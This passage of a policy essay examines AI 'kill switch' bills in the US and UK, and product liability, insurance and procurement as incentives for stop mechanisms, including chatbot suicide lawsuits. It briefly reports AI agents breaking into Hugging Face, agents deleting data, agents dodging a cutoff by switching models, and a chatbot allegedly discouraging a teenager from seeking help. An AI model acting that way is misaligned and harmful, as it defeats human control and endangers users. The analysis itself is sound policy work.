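Lieu's office also presents the bill as an answer to the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models. The government acted then because of a demonstration that users could get round a safeguard. Nobody had shown that the model hid anything, resisted a shutdown or pursued its own goal, so there was probably no covered incident under the bill. The bill doesn't restrict export controls, so the government could use them in the same way again.

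### Other bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce intervene before an incident. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk". That trigger fits internal models better than the Kill Switch Act's, but officials would have to predict a catastrophe instead of identifying an event that has already happened.

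The AI Emergency Button Act, from the Republican senator John Kennedy, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and he proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected this as a further delay. Because of Paul's objection, the Senate never voted on the bill's merits. ITPro notes that Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September.

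The Stop Rogue AI Act deals with organisations that have agents running on their networks, rather than with model developers. According to Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), it would direct the standards institute NIST to write guidance on listing every agent, verifying who built and operates it, monitoring it, and revoking its access at any time. Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply these safeguards when they buy and deploy agents. The backers include Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which sell network security and stand to gain from the demand. The aim is still sound, because the Kill Switch Act can't help a hospital that doesn't know which agents have access to its records.

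| Bill | Who would decide to stop an AI system | What would have to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer | Conditions the developer describes in advance |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | The company | The company judges a stop necessary |
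| Stop Rogue AI Act | The organisation whose network the agent uses | The organisation decides to revoke access |

As of 4 December 2026, none of the federal bills had become law. The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before unfinished bills lapse at the end of the session in early January. He will then join the leadership of the new Democratic majority, so he could reintroduce the bill from a stronger position.

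The new Congress will be more favourable to these bills but may lack the votes to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists mandatory kill switches among the ideas with support in both parties. But the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes President Trump as hostile to anything that could hinder the industry. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, so if everyone voted, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

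The parties also have to settle what happens to state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Lieu has said he would reject federal rules that prevent states from setting stricter ones. In November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let states keep stricter laws.

### The British amendment on data centres

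A British MP has proposed an amendment on data centres to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* links the amendment to the fear that a superintelligent AI could escape human control, and to the view that the country needs a last-resort way to shut such an AI down.

Unlike the American bills, acting on data centres doesn't depend on a company's revenue or on whether it sells the model, so it could reach a model used only inside a company or a foreign developer's system running in Britain. But it could also cut off unrelated customers, and it can't reach systems abroad, which matters because American companies dominate the AI that Britain uses.

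*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reported on 14 September that the UK government had rejected calls for an AI kill switch. The title's remark is about superintelligences created in the United States, which a UK switch might be unable to stop. This is a good argument against relying on a national switch alone, but a weaker one against having a switch at all, because a system running in Britain could also need stopping.

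Britain already has export controls under a 2002 law that could cover AI. They are mainly meant to keep dangerous technology from leaving the country, so they are poorly suited to dealing with a system that is causing harm in Britain.

### Would a mandated switch make AI safer?

Supporters argue that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems. Lieu's office also cites polling by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86% of voters supported requiring that ability. The poll shows that the general idea is popular, but not which incidents should trigger an order. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the switch to brakes, which let cars go fast. He argues that developers that can stop their agents will win customers in riskier markets. If so, many would build the switch without a law, and the stronger reason for a mandate is the harm to people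 who aren't customers.

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns of a "false baseline of safety", arguing that companies would meet the government's minimum and stop competing to be safer. This is a fair criticism of a rule that requires a capability but no proof that it works, because a company could comply with an untested procedure. The danger would be smaller if the agency ran realistic drills and published how long each company took to halt its agents, since companies could then compete on those times.

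Thierer also doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough. The incidents of 2026 partly support him. Officials acted fast in June, when they knew which system to stop, but in July even OpenAI didn't know at first that its own agents were responsible. The bill would give a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. Unlike California's SB 53, it has no shorter deadline for imminent danger.

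Another objection is that American rules would put American companies at a disadvantage, because Chinese companies wouldn't have to follow them. Thierer points to commercial drones, where he believes years of approvals let China take the lead. But the Kill Switch Act wouldn't require approval before release, and the companies it covers already control the servers their models run on, so the direct cost of compliance should be modest. Companies could lose more money from the risk of a sudden government order, because foreign customers may prefer a supplier that Washington can't shut down.

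Some critics doubt that any switch could work. In USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen explains that the program that runs an agent may be only 20 to 30 lines long and can change models when one provider cuts it off. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. He may be right about an agent that someone deliberately keeps running on a downloaded model. But most agents belong to firms that want to obey the law, and a switch that works for those agents is still worth having. His example also shows that the government may have to send the same order to several competing companies, and the bill has no procedure for coordinating them.

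### Services that depend on the halted model

A shutdown could harm people who did nothing wrong. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a kill switch could cause economic damage if officials used it too aggressively or without clear standards.

The Kill Switch Act only partly addresses the harm that an order could itself cause. The Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules. Each order must be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident, but the draft doesn't mention the harm from the order. The company doesn't have to warn users until after it receives the order, which may leave a hospital or payment firm no time to prepare.

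A decision to halt a model should weigh the cost of the halt against the harm it would prevent. Suppose a halt would cost users $40 million a day. If each further day of operation carried a 1% chance of $10 billion of harm, the expected harm would be $100 million a day, and a full halt would be worth the cost. If the chance were 0.1%, the expected harm would be only $10 million a day. Disabling only the dangerous capability might then be better, if the company had built a way to do so. The graduated measures would provide one, which is a good reason to make them compulsory. Officials would rarely know the probability this precisely, but they could at least ask the company which essential services use the model.

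### Who decides, and how someone could misuse the power

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. The Kill Switch Act gives the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security but leaves much open about what a shutdown would cover and when it would be justified. The Secretary may choose anything from suspending one account to shutting down the whole system, and must "determine" that an incident occurred, but the bill states no standard of proof.

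Kennedy's proposal leaves the decision to the company, which avoids giving officials this power. The company also knows its system best and can act fastest. But it loses money while its model is off, so it may hesitate, as refinery staff did when they kept a leaking unit running. It may also miss an incident or deny that one has happened.

Thierer argues that a government kill switch for any communications technology would be extraordinarily dangerous if abused, and he raises concerns about free speech. According to Reason magazine, Congress considered an "internet kill switch" in 2010 and dropped it partly because of similar concerns. Millions of people use AI systems to find information and to write, so an order against a model could also silence lawful speech. The concern extends to individual users, because companies would have to be able to suspend anyone the Secretary identifies as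 posing a risk of breaking the law or even the company's terms of service.

CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* makes a related argument, that mandatory switches threaten critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. Officials would have held copies of the keys, and the plan failed after a researcher found a flaw and few customers wanted the chip. Under this bill, the company keeps the controls and the government sends an order, so hackers who broke into the agency wouldn't automatically gain the power to shut down models. The comparison would be apt if the government held its own remote switch. Hackers could still try to forge an order, so companies would need a way to verify that orders were real.

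The bill contains some checks on misuse. An order requires a covered incident, Congress receives a report, and a court can review the decision. But the three officials involved all serve the president, the first appeal goes back to the Secretary who issued the order, and the bill exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from disclosure laws. A government that wanted to punish an AI company could keep the company's main product offline for a week before it had to answer the company's petition.

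Congress could reduce that danger by letting an emergency order take effect at once but expire after, say, seven days unless a judge found enough evidence to extend it. It could also require the Secretary to publish its grounds for the order, with sensitive technical details removed, and to tell the company what it must fix before restarting the system. A judge would then examine the evidence while the system was still off, and a government acting in bad faith would have little time to do damage before it had to defend the order.

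## Liability, insurance and purchasing as incentives

A firm may add a safeguard without a government order if leaving it out could mean losing a lawsuit, paying more for insurance or losing a large customer. In Shavell's model, lawsuits work only against firms that victims can identify and that can afford to pay. The companies behind the best-known chatbots mostly meet both conditions, so they are a good test of what liability can achieve.

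### When a missing stop makes a product defective

American courts distinguish manufacturing defects from design defects. A cracked handle on one kettle in a thousand is a manufacturing defect, but if every kettle's handle burns the user, the design is defective. A missing stop mechanism is a design defect because every copy of the AI system lacks it.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential 1998 summary of American law, treats a product's design as defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and its omission made the product not reasonably safe. An injured person therefore has to describe a safer version that the maker could have sold at an acceptable cost without spoiling the product.

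California uses two tests, and a product that fails either is defective. The first requires the product to be as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, once the injured person shows that the design caused the harm, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury weighs how likely and serious the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and drawbacks would have been.

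Courts have already held a manufacturer liable for leaving out a stop mechanism. In 2010 a Boston jury awarded $1.5 million to Carlos Osorio, who had badly injured his hand on a Ryobi table saw. His lawyers argued that the saw should have had a brake that detects skin and stops the blade within milliseconds, and an appeals court upheld the verdict. But most table saws sold in the United States over the next decade still lacked such a brake. The inventor held patents on it, and it added to the price of a cheap saw. A manufacturer may find it cheaper to pay an occasional award than to redesign every product.

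### A chatbot that didn't end the conversation

Raine and Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) applies these tests to a chatbot. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that he discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months, that it gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his mother, and that no safeguard ever ended a conversation. They argue that a safer design would have ended the conversation automatically and referred him to people who could help, and they want the court to order OpenAI to build this in.

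The family argues that such a stop was feasible because OpenAI's monitoring software, they allege, flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. They also note that ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in the family's examples ChatGPT declined one request and the user could carry on, which is a different safeguard from ending the conversation.

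Other companies' products are better evidence that an AI company can end or limit a conversation. In February 2023, Microsoft limited its Bing chatbot to five exchanges per conversation after long sessions had produced bizarre and hostile replies. In August 2025, Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations, but told the models not to use it when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

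Anthropic's exception reflects the main objection to an automatic stop, that it may leave a person in crisis alone. The same concern could explain a change in OpenAI's rules. TIME reports that OpenAI's 2022 guidelines told the chatbot to refuse conversations about self-harm outright, while the 2024 version said it "should not change or quit the conversation". The family believes OpenAI made the change to keep users engaged. Both motives may have played a part, and a jury would have to decide how much each mattered.

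In September 2025 a group of clinicians recommended that a chatbot immediately tell the user that it isn't human and can't provide the support they need, then direct them to someone they trust and to a crisis line. In engineering terms, this resembles a controlled stop more than a power cut. Simply closing the chat window would be a poor alternative, because the safe state is contact with another person.

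The trigger is also hard to set. By the family's count, 181 messages scored above 50% and 23 above 90%, so the choice of threshold would have greatly affected how often a stop occurred. Chatbots also handle so many messages that even rare false alarms add up. If users sent a billion messages a day and a detector wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would end as many as 100,000 conversations a day by mistake. Requiring several flags before a stop would reduce that number, but a novelist writing about suicide might still trigger them all.

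Checking each message separately can also miss the worst cases. The family alleges that Adam's last photograph, which showed his preparations, scored 0% for self-harm even though he had discussed suicide for months. A useful detector would have to check the earlier conversation too.

The same problem affects testing. The family cites an OpenAI document in which GPT-4o, the model Adam used, handled 100% of self-harm requests correctly in single-message tests, but only 73.5% in conversations of several exchanges. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. That strengthens the case for another alternative design, a limit on conversation length, which wouldn't depend on detecting a crisis. The limit would also interrupt people safely using the chatbot for long pieces of work.

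OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company argues Adam broke its terms of service, which forbid users to seek advice about self-harm. It adds that he had reported suicidal thoughts from the age of 11 and had told the chatbot that people ignored his requests for help. His health history bears on causation, and a court will need the full record to judge it. The argument from the terms of service is weaker. The terms forbid such use but don't prevent it, and the family is asking for a built-in limit that would. Product law generally expects makers to guard against misuse they can foresee, and OpenAI had written instructions for exactly this kind of conversation.

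### What the courts have decided so far

The first important ruling came in a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy against Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge let the design-defect claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned flaws in the app itself, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the chatbot's status as a product as still unsettled, which is fair because the parties settled before trial. The court therefore never decided whether the lack of a stop mechanism was a defect.

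OpenAI has also argued that ChatGPT isn't a product and so can't be a defective one. It made this argument in October 2026, when it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and by 25 November OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). If courts accept that ChatGPT isn't a product, victims would have to rely on other claims, such as negligence.

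Social media companies have already lost a comparable case. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user. Harrison Dupré (2026) explains in *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits* that the case concerned design features such as infinite scrolling, not what other users had posted. The judge upheld the verdict on 9 June. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) reports that she separated liability for design from liability for content, which federal law and the First Amendment may protect. Both companies planned to appeal.

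The distinction between design and content may affect which safeguards plaintiffs can successfully demand. A cap on conversation length applies regardless of what is said, so it is clearly a design feature. A stop triggered by talk of suicide depends on content, so the company can more easily argue that a court is regulating speech. The cap may therefore be easier to win in court, even though the content-based stop is better aimed at the danger.

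Most of the suits against OpenAI are far from a verdict. In February 2026 a California judge coordinated twelve of them, including the Raines' case. In July, Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen, that lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years. A federal judge let another suit continue in April, but he ruled only on whether it duplicated a state court case, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

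At least ten states had also sued OpenAI by the end of October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes how eight of them filed on the same day, mainly alleging that the company made false claims about safety and improperly collected children's data. Iowa added a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, after the break-in at Hugging Face. That claim is the most closely related to containing agents, but no court has yet ruled on it.

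Courts can act much faster when someone asks them to stop a single user. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her former partner would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge ordered the company to keep his account suspended. Her lawyer said the ruling took less than one business day. The order continued a suspension that OpenAI had imposed the day before she sued.

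### Which safeguards appeared after the suits

Almost as soon as the Raines sued, OpenAI promised to strengthen safeguards in longer conversations and make emergency services easier to reach (Fortune, 2025). It introduced parental controls the next month. Thubron reports that the company also stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, but relaxed other mental-health restrictions a month later.

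The timing suggests that the lawsuit, or the publicity around it, changed the product. But the family objected that parents had to find and switch on the new controls, and that the controls didn't end dangerous conversations. A later suit by another family raises the question of how well the safeguards worked. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that family's allegation that their son asked ChatGPT about ending his life in March 2026, and that it alerted neither his parents nor the authorities in the 23 days before he died. The court has not yet tested that account.

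In October 2025, Character.AI limited users under 18 to two hours a day of open-ended conversation with its characters, and in late November it barred them from such conversations altogether. The two-hour cap was a speed limit, and the ban was an interlock based on age. The company was facing several lawsuits, but regulators were also asking questions and senators had just proposed a similar ban, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to liability. The interlock works only if the company can tell which users are under 18.

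These cases all concern injury or death. Liability is a much weaker incentive to build the safeguards that businesses' AI agents need. If an agent deletes a company's database, American product liability law generally doesn't cover the purely financial loss. The company has to rely on its contract with the supplier, which usually caps what the supplier must pay.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

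Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which replaces European rules from 1985, explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Makers are liable for defects even if they took care, and they can't exclude this liability in their terms of use.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the people the product is for, and any ability it has to keep learning after release. An injured person doesn't have to describe a reasonable alternative design, although evidence that a stop mechanism was feasible would be useful. A product doesn't become defective just because a better one is released.

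Three changes matter most for built-in safeguards:

- A maker remains responsible for software that it still controls after the sale. If an update disables a stop, or the maker fails to supply an update needed for safety, the product may be defective.
- A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. This helps a claimant who can't see how a model was monitored or why nobody halted it.
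- A court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question. The AI Act's stop-button requirement could become such a rule, but its postponement means that claimants can't use it before December 2027 at the earliest.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. A private person whose AI agent wiped her family photographs could claim the cost of restoring them, but a company whose agent wiped its customer records couldn't claim for that loss. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity, but a firm that builds it into a commercial product is liable for the result.

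The directive takes effect through national laws, which each member state had to pass by 9 December 2026. The German government, for example, approved a bill in December 2025 to replace the country's existing act. If a state is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a victim generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. The new rules may therefore start at different times in different member states. Products already on the market stay under the old law until someone substantially modifies them, and lawyers will probably argue about which updates to an AI service count as substantial modifications.

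Nobody can yet show that the directive has changed an AI product. Firms may have prepared for it, but they were also preparing for the AI Act, and few explain why they add a particular safeguard.

### Lighter liability for certified systems

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the American lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed reduced liability as a reward for safety certification. A new agency would certify AI systems as safe, but developers could still sell uncertified ones. If a certified system caused harm, the victim would have to prove that someone had been negligent. If an uncertified system caused harm, its makers and sellers would be liable even if they had been careful (strict liability), and the victim could claim the full amount from any one of them.

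The value of a certificate depends on how often a careful firm would face claims. Suppose a developer expects its system to cause $20 million of harm a year despite reasonable care. It would owe the full $20 million without a certificate, but little with one unless it had been negligent. It would therefore be willing to spend $5 million on a stop mechanism that the agency required for certification. A small developer with only $1 million to lose would save at most that amount, so it would have no reason to apply. Scherer's reward therefore attracts rich firms more than it attracts the judgment-proof firms that most concern Shavell.

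Scherer's proposal also would not ban new designs, since a developer could test an unfamiliar safeguard without waiting for approval. But people harmed by certified systems would find it harder to win compensation, so the scheme's value would depend on the quality of its certification test.

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, contained a similar exchange. The attorney general would have authorised private organisations to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have had a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. This was potentially more generous to developers than Scherer's scheme, which kept certified developers liable for negligence. Private certifiers might also have competed for customers by setting easy tests. Without the defence, a developer would benefit from certification only through its reputation, customers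 and insurers.

Scherer's scheme is still a proposal, so the case for it is theoretical. The most immediate practical question is whether insurers will reward a certificate when the courts don't.

### Insurers are excluding AI as well as covering it

Insurers could reward safeguards by charging less to firms that have them. Cyber insurance gives some reason to think this could work. After heavy losses to ransomware around 2020, many insurers refused to cover firms that didn't use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Multi-factor authentication was cheap, standard and easy to check, which isn't yet true of a stop mechanism for AI agents.

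Many insurers have so far preferred to exclude AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for January 2026 that remove generative AI from general liability cover. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use them.

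An insurance exclusion applies equally to a firm that has tested its stop mechanism and one that has none. It can still encourage safety in a firm with enough assets to pay for the harm it causes, but if a firm can't pay, its victims go uncompensated.

Insurers hesitate to cover AI partly because one fault could affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms for up to $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a full claim in a given year. The expected cost is $100 million a year, whether or not the failures are linked. If the firms fail independently, the insurer will almost always face between 70 and 130 claims, so it can set a premium with confidence. If they all use the same model and fail together, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing that year and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion, a loss few insurers could survive.

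A stop mechanism at the model's provider could make the risk of a faulty model easier to insure, because halting the model early would limit how many customers it harmed. The insurer would want proof that the provider could detect the fault and act in time. It would also have to consider claims from customers whose business the halt interrupted.

Some insurers do cover AI. Munich Re has sold policies against poor performance by AI systems since 2018, and Armilla began offering similar cover through the Lloyd's market in London in 2025. Armilla assesses a model before insuring it and pays if the model's performance later falls too far. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and regular tests. The standard covers, for example, unsafe use of tools and plans for responding to failures.

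Such tests give suppliers a commercial reason to fit safeguards, but there is little public evidence of how strong that reason is. None of these insurers appears to have published figures on how much a working stop lowers the premium, so the claim that premiums reward built-in stops is still mostly an expectation. An insurer that requires a stop before it offers any cover creates a clearer incentive than one that gives an unspecified discount.

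### Safety features in government cars

A large customer can demand a feature without making it compulsory for anyone else. In August 1964, the US Congress required the cars that federal agencies bought to meet safety standards. The General Services Administration, which buys goods for the government, published 17 standards for 1967 model-year cars, covering features such as padded instrument panels, dual brakes and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash.

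Manufacturers also put many of these features in the cars they sold to the public. Building a separate version for the government would have been expensive, and the government bought tens of thousands of cars a year. In 1966 Congress passed a general vehicle safety law and told regulators to base the first standards on existing ones. The regulators issued 20 standards in January 1967, many of which came from the purchasing rules.

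These purchasing rules are the best evidence that purchasing can change products and prepare the way for a general law. They gave regulators standards that manufacturers had already shown they could meet. Other events also contributed. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* appeared in 1965, and congressional hearings put manufacturers under heavy pressure. Without those, the features might have spread more slowly.

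AI suppliers wouldn't necessarily extend a safeguard to all their customers. A car factory saves money by building one version, but an AI supplier can switch a feature on for one customer's account only. A government that wanted wider benefits would have to ask for features that are cheaper to build into the whole service, such as a register of running agents and a tested way to cut them off.

### What public buyers ask of AI suppliers

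Few purchasing rules ask for a stop, and those that do leave much to the buyer:

| Buyer | Main document | What it asks for | Is a stop required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US civilian agencies | Two White House budget office memoranda (April 2025) | Testing, monitoring and human oversight of high-impact AI | The agency must ensure a fail-safe "when practicable" |
| US military | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Human judgment over the use of force | Yes, for autonomous weapons |
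| UK government | Procurement note PPN 017 and the *AI Playbook* (2025) | Disclosure of AI use, meaningful human control | No specific stop |
| EU public bodies | Model contract clauses (2025) | For high-risk AI, oversight duties close to the AI Act's | Only if the buyer adopts the clauses |

The European clauses could be useful while the AI Act's stop requirement is on hold. A city buying software to assess benefit claims could put the oversight duties in its contract now and require the supplier to show it has met them before the city pays. Because the clauses are voluntary, their effect depends on how many buyers use them and whether anyone checks the result.

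The US government has also used its purchasing power to set conditions on how AI models behave. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to require that the language models they buy be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The government hasn't yet made a tested stop mechanism a condition of purchase.

The military's rule is the most specific. Autonomous weapons must have clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate their functions. They must also complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator before continuing. The rule therefore combines a stop mechanism with limits on where and for how long the system may act. But it covers weapons, so it usually doesn't apply to an AI system that analyses intelligence or writes software for the military. The military also doesn't publish test results,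 so outsiders can't tell how many designs the rule has changed.

### When the buyer wants fewer restrictions

A buyer can also press a supplier to remove restrictions, as the same department did in 2026. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions, arguing among other things that current models weren't reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement.

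On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. That label is normally meant for suppliers that could let an adversary sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the litigation continued.

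Anthropic's restrictions were contract terms, so they were more rules for the user than parts of the product. But the case also depended on who could stop the system. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation. The company answered that it had no remote kill switch for models running on the military's classified networks and no access that would let it interfere.

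Both sides therefore treated a stop controlled by the supplier as a danger to the buyer. This is consistent with the Pentagon's own rule, which gives a weapon's off-switch to its operator. An army has good reason to want a stop that it controls and a supplier can't use, and a hospital or bank might want the same. But a buyer with sole control of the stop can also decide never to use it.

The dispute also gave other suppliers a reason to accommodate the Pentagon. OpenAI announced an agreement with it on the day of Trump's order. OpenAI said the agreement ruled out similar uses, and that it would keep control of its safety software and provide its models only through the cloud. If that holds in practice, some safeguards survived as part of the product even though Anthropic's contract terms had not. The public can judge the agreement only from the limited parts released.

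### Stop terms in private contracts

Private buyers could ask for stop mechanisms without any of these political difficulties, but they rarely publish their contracts, so it is hard to know how many do. The clearest requirements come from financial regulation. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks and insurers to have termination rights in their contracts with technology suppliers, and exit plans for suppliers that support critical functions. These terms help a bank leave a supplier over weeks or months, but they don't ensure that it can halt an AI agent in the middle of a payment run.

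A contract for agents would have to be more precise. A buyer might require the supplier to stop all its agents, including any helper programs, within one minute of an order. The supplier would also have to keep the logs, list unfinished tasks and pass a drill twice a year, and its fee would be reduced if it failed. The buyer would need its own way to revoke the agents' credentials in case the supplier didn't respond.

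Large companies can negotiate such terms, while small ones usually have to accept the supplier's standard contract. Small companies would benefit from a large buyer's demands only if the supplier then offered the same stop to everyone, as carmakers did with the safety features the government demanded as a buyer. An industry certificate could help, because a small firm can ask for a certificate more easily than it can write a contract or run a drill. The firm would still need to know whether the certifier had tested the stop or only read the manual.
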